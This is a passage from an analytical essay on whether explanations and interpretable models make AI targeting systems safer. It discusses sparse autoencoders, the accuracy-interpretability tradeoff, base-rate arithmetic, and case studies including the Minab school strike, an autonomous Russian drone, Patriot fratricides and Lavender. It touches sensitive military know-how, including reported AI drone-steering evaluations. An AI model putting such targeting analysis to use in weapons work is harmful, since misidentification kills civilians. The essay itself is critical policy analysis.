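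Looking inside a model does not yet reliably explain its behaviour. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can label, such as "military vehicle". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that versions with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A label that makes sense to a person is therefore weak evidence that the tool has found something the model uses. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, helped an AI system predict how changes to the input would alter the model's behaviour. None of them did.

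The same study shows that changing the input and rerunning the model is a better way to find causes. A model called Gemma had misdescribed a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two misleading variables, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Investigations like this cost one or two dollars each. The analyst could likewise delete the colonel's remark and run the model 30 more times. If the model then answers "launcher" much less often, she will know that the remark mattered, whatever the written reasoning contains. There is usually time to do this before a planned strike.

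### When a false explanation is worse than none

A careful ministry will test a classifier on a new type of ground, such as tarmac, if it comes without any explanation. The ministry may skip that test if the classifier comes with heat maps that highlight the launch tube, because it thinks it already knows what the classifier relies on.

Suppose such maps appear for 95% of sound classifiers and 90% of faulty ones, because the tube has strong edges. If a ministry initially gives the classifier a 50% chance of being sound, seeing the maps should raise that estimate to only 51%, so they are almost worthless as evidence even though they look like proof. If the ministry relies on them to cancel a trial that would have exposed a fault, it would have been better off without them.

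False explanations can also send engineers after the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign, while the written explanation for the car's behavior is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed this explanation would look for a problem in detection and miss the faulty classification. If engineers made the same mistake after a wrongful strike, every copy of the targeting system could stay in service with the original fault, and a court might blame an officer for overlooking a stated reason that had nothing to do with the system's output.

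Faithfulness matters less when an explanation only directs someone to evidence she can check for herself. *PAHD* (2024) proposes a method for recognising vehicles in radar images that would give operators the features behind a label, the system's confidence in it, and the probabilities of other labels. If the display draws an analyst's attention to a launch tube and she can see that it is one, she has learned something about the target even if the classifier was responding to the gravel. However, she still does not know whether to trust the classifier on the next photograph, where the tube may be under a net.

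## Whether explainable models are less accurate

An army that doesn't trust explanations added afterwards can use a model that people can read directly. For the hypothetical launcher classifiers, doing so lowered accuracy from 96% to 92.5%. Researchers disagree about whether readable models have to be less accurate in practice, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as readable.

### Defining the cost

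For any task, the cost of explainability is the lowest error rate an interpretable model can reach minus the lowest error rate any model can reach:

C = min E(f) over all f in I − min E(f) over all f in F

Here E(f) is the share of objects that model f misclassifies, F is the set of all possible models, and I is the set of models that people can read. If the best readable classifier misclassifies 7.5% of vehicles and the best classifier of any kind misclassifies 4%, the loss of accuracy is 3.5 percentage points. The loss can't be negative, because every model in I is also in F. If a readable model beats an opaque one in an experiment, the opaque one was not the best possible model.

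The loss of accuracy grows as the standard for "readable" gets stricter, since fewer models then qualify for I. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) points out that for linear models, which add up weighted features, interpretability often means sparsity, where only a few features have any weight. The best model with five features can't have a lower error rate than the best model with up to fifty, and it will often have a higher one.

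Explaining an opaque model afterwards does not make it less accurate. Petkovic (2022) notes in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"* that explanation methods generally analyse models that engineers have already trained. A heat map of the launcher photograph does not change the label or the 90% score. A treaty that required only post hoc explanations would therefore not make any weapon less accurate, though the explanations might be false. The tradeoff arises only if the model itself has to be interpretable.

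### The DARPA chart

The belief in a tradeoff owes much to a chart that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published in 2016 when it invited researchers to join its Explainable AI programme. The chart plots "learning performance" against "explainability". Neural networks score highest on performance and lowest on explainability, decision trees do the reverse, and other methods fall in between. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote that there seems to be an "inherent tension" between the two qualities, but they called the chart "notional".

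In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubted that anyone could draw a fair version. For example, comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would not show that interpretable models are less accurate. A fair chart would also need an explainability axis that reflects what users understand. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) noted that there was little to no empirical evidence of the tradeoff from the user's point of view, and they designed their study to fill that gap.

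DARPA's programme aimed to avoid the tradeoff. It began in May 2017, was to last four years, and funded eleven teams to build models that were easier to explain but still performed well. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, Turek, lists results from near the end. The slides reproduce the chart, still marked "notional", and add the programme's own techniques without giving measurements for either axis.

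Turek concluded that explanation techniques can make a model more accurate. One method, Guided Zoom, compares the evidence behind a network's first answer with the evidence the network relied on in training, and changes the answer if the two are inconsistent. It raised a standard network's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. According to the slides, it is particularly effective for telling apart very similar classes, such as variants of an aircraft. But the underlying network remains opaque, so these results don't show that an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one.

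DARPA also found that the 12,700 participants in its studies preferred AI systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. The slides don't give the size of the tradeoff between accuracy and explainability that the programme started from.

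### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her best evidence comes from structured data, that is, tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She writes that complex models often do no better than simple ones when such data is well prepared.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A program that searches for short lists of rules produced an alternative model with only three rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives.

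Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and that experts designed it without machine learning, so beating it shows little about neural networks. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default and then to explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well. Petkovic likewise reports that in several biomedical tasks with tabular data, models using only the top 2% to 4% of features were almost as accurate as models using all of them.

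Rudin's explanation for such results is the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

R = all f in F for which E(f) ≤ E(best) + ε

Any finite dataset leaves some doubt about which model is best, so many models of different kinds may come within a small margin, ε, of the best model's accuracy. If there are many such models and they vary enough, at least one is probably simple. If one is interpretable, using it instead of the best model lowers accuracy by at most ε.

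If a classifier with a true accuracy of 96% is tested on 1,000 vehicles, chance alone will typically move its result by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a classifier with an accuracy of 95.5%. One of the possible classifiers in that range might be short enough for an operator to read.

Finding it is another matter. Rudin's method looks for the model that minimises

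(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the accuracy that the designer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. For the Florida data it found the best possible list in under a minute.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, accepts that accuracy almost always conflicts with sparsity, especially in very small models, but finds no evidence of a general conflict between accuracy and interpretability. The distinction is sound, since a long model can still be readable to someone with a week to study it. But an operator with two minutes needs a short model, so the conflict with sparsity still matters in targeting.

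She also argues that a model people can read is easier to improve after its first version. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had recorded them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Its most accurate final models were sparse. An army that can read its classifier might be able to improve it in the same way, if it has time to rebuild it.

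### Why images are harder

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply most directly to Rudin in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They argue only that a tradeoff exists for some real tasks, which is compatible with her claim that it is not inevitable, so the dispute is over which tasks involve a tradeoff.

Their best evidence is the history of image recognition. For decades, engineers specified by hand the features a computer should look for in a picture, but the results were never good enough. Neural networks that learned their own features then did far better. Crook and his co-authors think these networks use patterns too complicated for a simple model to learn. Even people who know what a lorry looks like can't define one in terms of the brightness of pixels.

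Crook and colleagues also question the Rashomon argument. Rudin assumes that the set of good models is usually large and that a large set will contain a simple one, but they see no rigorous argument for either assumption. Decision trees are considered interpretable, but one with thousands of branches is unreadable. And even if a good simple model exists, it may be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

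Crook and colleagues therefore add development time to the tradeoff. With two years, engineers might build a classifier that is both readable and accurate, but with six weeks they may have to choose. Crook and colleagues also insist that, for a fair comparison, engineers who prefer a black box should get the same two years to analyze it. That seems right, and it slightly weakens the lesson of the New York project, because a team with an opaque model and good tools might have found some of the same errors.

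Their case is convincing for raw images. Rudin concedes that neural networks have brought major gains in computer vision and that counting pixels doesn't measure simplicity. For photographs, she proposes neural networks whose last steps people can follow, rather than lists of rules. Prototype models, for example, compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

Weapons and targeting software use both kinds of data. A munition like the Harpy compares radar signals with a library, and a ship's defences can work from an object's speed, height and course. These are short lists of meaningful numbers, so a readable model may well be just as accurate. The same could be true of software that recommends houses as targets on the basis of phone records and visits, which is also where the legal case for explanations is strongest. A drone's camera, an imaging radar or a video feed produces thousands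 or millions of numbers that mean nothing individually, and Rudin's results on arrests and credit are little evidence of how much accuracy a readable model would lose there.

### Measured gaps on birds and cars

Researchers usually test interpretable image models on a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The first papers reported encouraging results, but in vague terms. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) reported that their prototype network had "comparable accuracy" to its opaque counterpart, and that several prototype networks combined were on a par with some of the best networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported "competitive task accuracy" on birds and X-rays for models that first score named features and then compute the label from those scores. Either phrase could cover a gap large enough to matter, since a difference of one percentage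 point means 100 more errors for every 10,000 objects.

Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, give more precise comparisons, two of them from earlier work on a standard network called ResNet-50 and two from their own work on DINOv2, a newer and much larger type of network:

| Network and photographs | Opaque version | Interpretable version | Errors per 10,000 with the interpretable version |
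| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, birds | 83.9% | 82.9% | 100 more |
| ResNet-50, cars | 92.5% | 92.1% | 40 more |
| DINOv2, birds | 87.9% | 88.3% | 40 fewer |
| DINOv2, cars | 91.7% | 94.0% | 230 fewer |

The interpretable versions use only 50 features and assign five of them to each species or type of car. The model chooses the class whose five features have the highest combined strength. Two similar blackbird species, for example, share four features, and the model tells them apart by the fifth, which for one species responds to the beak. The DINOv2 version was just as accurate with only 40 features and four per class.

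The gains in the last two rows don't mean that interpretability makes models more accurate. The opaque version was a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that it scored lower than DINOv2's developers had reported with a fuller method. A better opaque classifier might have scored higher than the interpretable version. The result also depended on the size of the underlying network, since the interpretable version's accuracy on birds fell to 86.5% with a larger one. The table does show that the accuracy gap can be a percentage point or less, even for photographs.

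*AnyBottle* (2026) also suggests that explainable models need not be less accurate. Its method builds a concept bottleneck without requiring people to label the concepts. On six image datasets, it matched or beat the opaque model it learned from. However, it takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, so their labels may not match what the network uses.

Other designs have lost more accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that forcing every decision through named concepts often lowers accuracy. Some engineers have recovered the loss by adding unnamed channels that carry extra information past the concepts, but this makes part of the decision unreadable. The paper instead proposes training the readable part to imitate an opaque model's answers, which adds no such channels.

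### What a stricter standard costs

A small accuracy gap is reassuring only if the interpretable model works the way it appears to. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested this on the bird photographs. They began by giving ordinary classifiers the 112 features that people had marked as visible in each photograph, such as the colour of the wing. The best classifier identified the species only 37.5% of the time, which was suspicious because concept bottleneck models supposedly decide from the same features and commonly score over 70%.

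Some of the extra accuracy came from information in parts of the model that users don't see, rather than from the concepts. One popular design identified 76.9% of the birds, but a classifier given only its concept scores identified 69.7%.

The concept scores themselves also contained more than their names suggest. A network that sees the whole bird can recognise the species first and then report "curved beak" because birds of that species have one, even if the beak is hidden. To prevent this, Saralajew and colleagues used networks that had to base each concept on one small square of the picture, and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the resulting scores:

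| What each concept score can draw on | Concepts correct | Species correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A square of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A square of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A square of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the first row to the second adds about 2,900 errors per 10,000 birds. This greatly overstates the accuracy that must be lost by using honest concepts. A single online worker had marked the features in each photograph, often wrongly, and a longer or better list of features might recover much of the lost accuracy. Small squares also cut off shapes that are legitimate evidence, as they would cut off a launcher's long outline. Telling 200 species apart is also harder than telling a launcher from a lorry. Still, the experiment shows that some of the smallest accuracy gaps between explainable models and others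 depend on a loose definition of "interpretable".

Even small squares didn't guarantee that a concept's score measured the feature it was named for. When every photograph of a species carried the same labels, the network often used the bird's head as evidence for features of its body, wings and tail. In the popular design, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. If an analyst corrected the "launch tube" score in such a model, the correction might not have the effect she expected, because the score partly measured something else.

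### One point on the road

Of 10,000 vehicles on the imaginary road, 1,000 are launchers and 9,000 are civilian. The opaque classifier makes 400 errors, marking 300 civilian vehicles as launchers and missing 100 launchers. If a readable model were one percentage point less accurate and made the same mix of errors, it would mark 75 more civilian vehicles as launchers and miss 25 more launchers. In the original example, where the gap is 3.5 points, the readable model marks 300 more civilian vehicles as launchers and misses 50 more launchers.

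The army could shift some of this harm from civilian drivers to the people within the launchers' range by raising the readable model's threshold. A one-point gap may also be hard to detect. If an army tests each classifier on a different set of 1,000 vehicles, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about that size. With 10,000 vehicles each, the gap would be easy to distinguish from chance.

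None of the comparisons above used radar images or pictures from a military drone. Photographs of birds and cars are usually sharp and taken from nearby, so results from them may not apply to military images. A comparison on radar images could also be misleading. In the study of eight radar classifiers by Li and colleagues, the network with the highest test accuracy relied most on the background. A readable model that used only the vehicle might score lower on the same test, and the difference would be attributed to explainability even though part of the opaque network's score came from the background.

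Rudin made two proposals that would help a ministry compare black boxes with interpretable models. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The second would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For weapons, this one is easier to adopt because states wouldn't have to agree on how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. A supplier of launcher classifiers would have to build the best interpretable version it could, test both versions on the same vehicles, and report false positives and missed launchers separately. The supplier would have little reason to try hard on the interpretable version, so the ministry would do better to have someone else build it.

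## Whether accuracy measured in tests holds in combat

Even a careful comparison of two launcher classifiers shows only how well they did on the vehicles in the test. A commander needs to know how often they will be wrong on a particular road in a particular week, and that error rate can be very different from the one measured in the test. Armies seldom publish test results for targeting software, so outsiders rely mostly on arithmetic, simulations and the few strikes that journalists and investigators have examined.

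### When targets are rare

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 objects, such as vehicles and buildings, 100 are military. An army's software finds 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 military objects and 198 civilian ones, so about two in three of its flags are wrong. Its accuracy is still 98%, because it correctly ignores 9,702 civilian objects.

The share of flags that are correct is

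rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the share of objects that are military, r is the share of military objects the software finds, and f is the share of civilian objects it wrongly flags. If r stays at 95% and f at 2%, the result depends entirely on p:

| Military objects among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
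| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 200 | 95% |

A supplier who tests the software on equal numbers of launchers and lorries can truthfully report that 98% of its flags are right. The supplier may have an honest reason for using equal numbers, because if only 1% of the pictures showed launchers, the test would need 100,000 pictures to include 1,000 launchers. But the 98% depends on that even mix, so the ministry has to ask for r and f separately and then estimate how rare launchers are where it will use the software.

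That estimate also changes during a war. If the army destroys 90 of the 100 military objects and keeps searching, about 95% of the software's new flags will be wrong. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites a report that by July the head of US Central Command was telling Washington that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Targets that software proposes at that stage deserve more suspicion than those it proposed on the first day, even if the software hasn't changed.

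The army can check flagged objects again before striking them. If a second sensor with the same error rates checked all 293, it would confirm about 90 of the military objects and only 4 of the civilian ones, so about 4% of the remaining flags would be wrong. This works only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently, because a milk tanker that looks like a launcher to both would pass both checks.

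An autonomous weapon that attacked everything the software flagged in this district would hit two civilian objects for every military one. In a stretch of sea that contained only enemy warships, the same weapon could not hit a civilian object. This difference is a strong practical argument for the ICRC's limits on where such weapons may operate, because commanders can choose where to send a weapon but can't improve its classifier in the field.

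### How many clean trials are enough

To reduce how often a classifier wrongly flags civilian vehicles, a ministry has to be able to measure the error rate, which takes many trials when errors are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a share e of civilian vehicles, its chance of making no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

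After 300 trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials, or about 4,700 trials if one error occurs.

Even 3,000 clean trials may not be enough when targets are rare. A classifier that passes them all could still flag just under 0.1% of civilian objects, or about 10 in the district above. With 95 correct flags, nearly one flag in ten would then be wrong. The real rate could be much lower, since 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate. An army whose only alternative is to shell the whole road might reasonably accept a classifier after 300 clean trials.

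The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one flight over the same ten lorries are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If a ministry wants the same assurance for three kinds of terrain in four kinds of weather, and can't assume that results carry over between them, it needs 3,000 clean trials for each of the 12 combinations, or 36,000 in total. It may have to repeat them all after a software update.

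Readable models have an advantage here that accuracy scores don't show, because testers can predict some of their behaviour by reading them. If a classifier's written rules exclude any vehicle shorter than six metres, testers only have to check that it measures length correctly to know that it will never flag a vehicle that short. With an opaque network, they would have to run trials on thousands of short vehicles.

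### From the test range to the front

The arithmetic assumes that the objects in combat resemble those in the test. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives an idea of how much conditions can matter. Its researchers had AI models write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle that the researchers had already marked. The best results came from a model called Claude Opus 5:

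| Simulated vehicle | Attempts that hit it |
| --- | --- |
| Parked, in colours that stand out | 80% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% |
| Changing speed, with clutter beside the road | 30% |
| In colours close to the background | 8% |
| Camouflaged, evading or among decoys | Close to none |

The hit rate averaged 20% across the experiment's nine settings, but it was much higher in the easiest setting and much lower in the hardest.

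The test used simple graphics, not a military system, and Anthropic notes that real drones may have better cameras or a separate module for following a target. Most failures were also misses rather than attacks on the wrong vehicle. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how drones in service would perform. The steep fall between settings is more relevant, because a ministry that had tested only bright, parked cars would have expected 80% in every setting. Equipment also changes. An army may fit a new camera to its drones, or the enemy may receive a launcher that is missing from the training data.

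Ordinary tests count errors that happen by chance, but an enemy who disguises his vehicles is trying to cause errors. Suppose a classifier mistakes one launcher in 1,000 for a lorry. If the enemy finds out what causes that mistake, he can try to reproduce it with every launcher he has. The army may then lower the confidence threshold to find the launchers it is missing, endangering more civilians. If this raises the share of civilian objects that the software flags from 2% to 4%, the software will wrongly flag 396 objects in the district instead of 198. Directive 3000.09 in effect requires testers to play the part of the enemy, but they will find only the tricks they think of.

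Training labels can also be wrong. Suppose analysts labelled 1,000 people in old footage as fighters, but 200 were civilians. A model that copied the analysts perfectly would score 100% on a test that used the same labels, even though one in five of the people it called fighters were civilians. More tests with labels that contained the same mistakes would not reveal the problem. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* gives the example of American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, which sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. It argues that AI trained on those campaigns could repeat their excesses.

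The article doesn't identify any system trained on those records, so this is a plausible risk, not a documented fault. The risk is small for rocket launchers, since engineers can photograph known launchers. It is much greater for software that classifies people, such as Israel's Lavender, because often nobody established who the people in the data were.

Explanations have the clearest advantage over accuracy scores when the labels used to test the software are wrong. Software that reproduces those labels gets a perfect score, even if it calls a man a fighter because of his sex, age and town. Testing against the same labels can't reveal this problem, but an officer who sees the software's real reasons can reject them.

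Finally, armies often don't find out what they hit. Suppose 10 of 100 strikes hit civilians by mistake. If the army investigates 30 of the strikes, finds 3 mistakes and counts the other 70 strikes as successes, it will record an error rate of 3% when the real rate is 10%. If it then trains the next version of the software on all the supposed successes, the training data will include 7 strikes on civilians labeled as correct. Explanations of the software's choices can't fix this if nobody investigates the strikes.

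Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He is right that an army that doesn't check can't know whether its tools are making things better. But checking matters most if the army can still change or withdraw the tool, and it cannot protect the people hit in the first strikes.

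### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*), though other counts differ slightly. The United States almost certainly fired the missiles, since they were Tomahawks and no other country in the war is known to have them.

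The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and other American news organisations.

These accounts largely agree about the intelligence. The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed its brightly painted walls and sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against recent images.

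An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, but in a system that was not connected to the main target database.

AI's role is less clear. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's report that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that others were responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated that its software had failed. Officials had called an AI error unlikely early in the inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

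Palantir and the anonymous officials could both be right, because software can work as its makers intended while its users rely on it for a check it doesn't perform. Maven's users also had little time to do that check themselves. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody from the teams that assess civilian harm reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

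AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission emphasised a different failure. It found that the United States had not adequately verified the intelligence it relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. The mission concluded that the Americans had acted recklessly and that the attack was a war crime. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether AI was involved, since the duty to verify the target would have been the same.

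An accuracy test might well have missed the problem, because if testers had scored Maven on how well it found and ranked the military sites in the database, they would have counted the school as a correct answer. Scale makes such errors more dangerous. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. Nobody has published the share of entries behind those strikes that were correct, but if it was 99%, there would still have been about 10 bad targets on the first day and 130 in the month.

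Explaining a neural network's reasoning would probably not have saved the school, because there is no public evidence that a network misread an image. The explanation "listed as part of a naval base" would have been faithful but still misleading. A display that showed the label's age next to a recent image could have helped, and an officer with only two minutes could have understood it. But no display could have included the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had connected the two systems.

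After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven new tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and they have already found some anomalies. These tools are closer to a second check than to an explanation, and their value depends on how often they are right. Recent images don't guarantee a correct answer. In tests by the evaluation company Vals, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a military target in 69% of trials with satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). A ministry would have to test the checking software as carefully as the targeting software.

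Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target, because the software is only one part of a larger targeting system. That seems right, and it applies to testing too. In an exercise, an army could plant 300 civilian sites with outdated military labels in its database, give the staff a wartime deadline and count how many of the sites reached the final strike list. If none did, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of that error would be about 1%. This would test the database, the software and the people together, unlike a test of the classifier alone.

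### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit the wall of a building next to the station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In August, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers and experts had concluded that nobody was steering it.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals. Wreckage from drones of this type contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian experts read the code and terrain images on one unencrypted computer and said the code showed what kinds of targets the drone had learned to recognise. They believe that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then chose the exact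 target there, perhaps a propane tank.

This is good evidence that Russia is testing such drones, but weaker evidence that the drone that killed the three people was one of them. The Times' reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in their article. All the forensic findings come from one side in the war. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas would not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have followed a programmed route. The code is stronger evidence than the missing antennas. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI guidance.

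If the Ukrainian account is correct, it is still unclear whether the software misidentified anything. It may have mistaken the wall for a propane tank, or it may have recognised a tank and failed to steer into it. Better recognition might not have protected anyone, because accurately striking a propane tank at a petrol station would put customers in great danger. Such a strike would count as a success in a test of tank recognition, even if the station was crowded. Even if the station was a lawful target because it was supplying Ukrainian forces, the attackers would have had to weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, which is a separate judgement from recognising a tank.

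Nobody could have read an explanation during the flight, because the drone had no link to an operator. Experts could apparently work out afterwards from the unencrypted code what such drones were looking for. That could matter a great deal to a prosecutor, because it points to the people who chose petrol stations as targets. A deeper explanation of the network's output might reveal why the drone hit the wall, but that would mainly help Russian engineers make later drones hit the tank instead.

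## Whether human reviewers catch errors, and whether explanations help them

In many attacks, a person sees the software's output before anyone fires. That person protects civilians only by rejecting wrong outputs. Reviewers who accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, let mistaken strikes through. Reviewers can also reject correct output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and this leaves real launchers free to fire.

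### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that intercepts missiles and aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's operators saw a symbol showing such a missile heading straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have replied automatically that it was friendly, but they got no reply, probably because a fault had cut the system's power. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

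The crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the ten seconds UNIDIR gives for a Patriot operator's veto. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

An explanation of the software's reasoning might not have helped. "Flight path fits an anti-radiation missile, no friendly reply" would have described that reasoning accurately, but the crew more or less knew it already. They needed to know that friendly aircraft were nearby, and the communications equipment through which they could have learned this was still on its way from the United States.

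After this, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. John Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this failed too. Batteries kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. Radar interference then caused the system to detect a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare and not realising that this would release a weapon. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found an American F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

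Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also thinks people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Real targets were also rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights. By Hawley's count Patriot made 11 engagements, so two in 11 were against friendly aircraft, even though the software must have classified nearly all the aircraft it saw correctly. The board recommended giving operators more control, but human control can take too long. After the second shootdown the air force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific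 approval, which ballistic missiles often leave no time to get, although no more missiles came after that.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, had given almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Meyer (2024) summarises the claims in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands of civilian deaths*. They came from unnamed intelligence officers, and his magazine, Fortune, could not verify them. The list of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000 people. Officers reportedly knew that the system was only 90% accurate, but spent seconds on each potential target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

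Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes a source who said human review took about 20 seconds per target and called the human role a "rubber stamp". The Israeli army reportedly did not require officers to find out why the system had chosen someone.

If one entry in ten was wrong, 3,700 people were on that list by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch only the mistakes that involved women, however long an officer spent on it.

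The Israeli military (IDF) replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Later that year the Washington Post reported, in its own investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. At the start of the war, the army cut the number of human sources required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another source said that at times it was enough for the target to be male. The IDF told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

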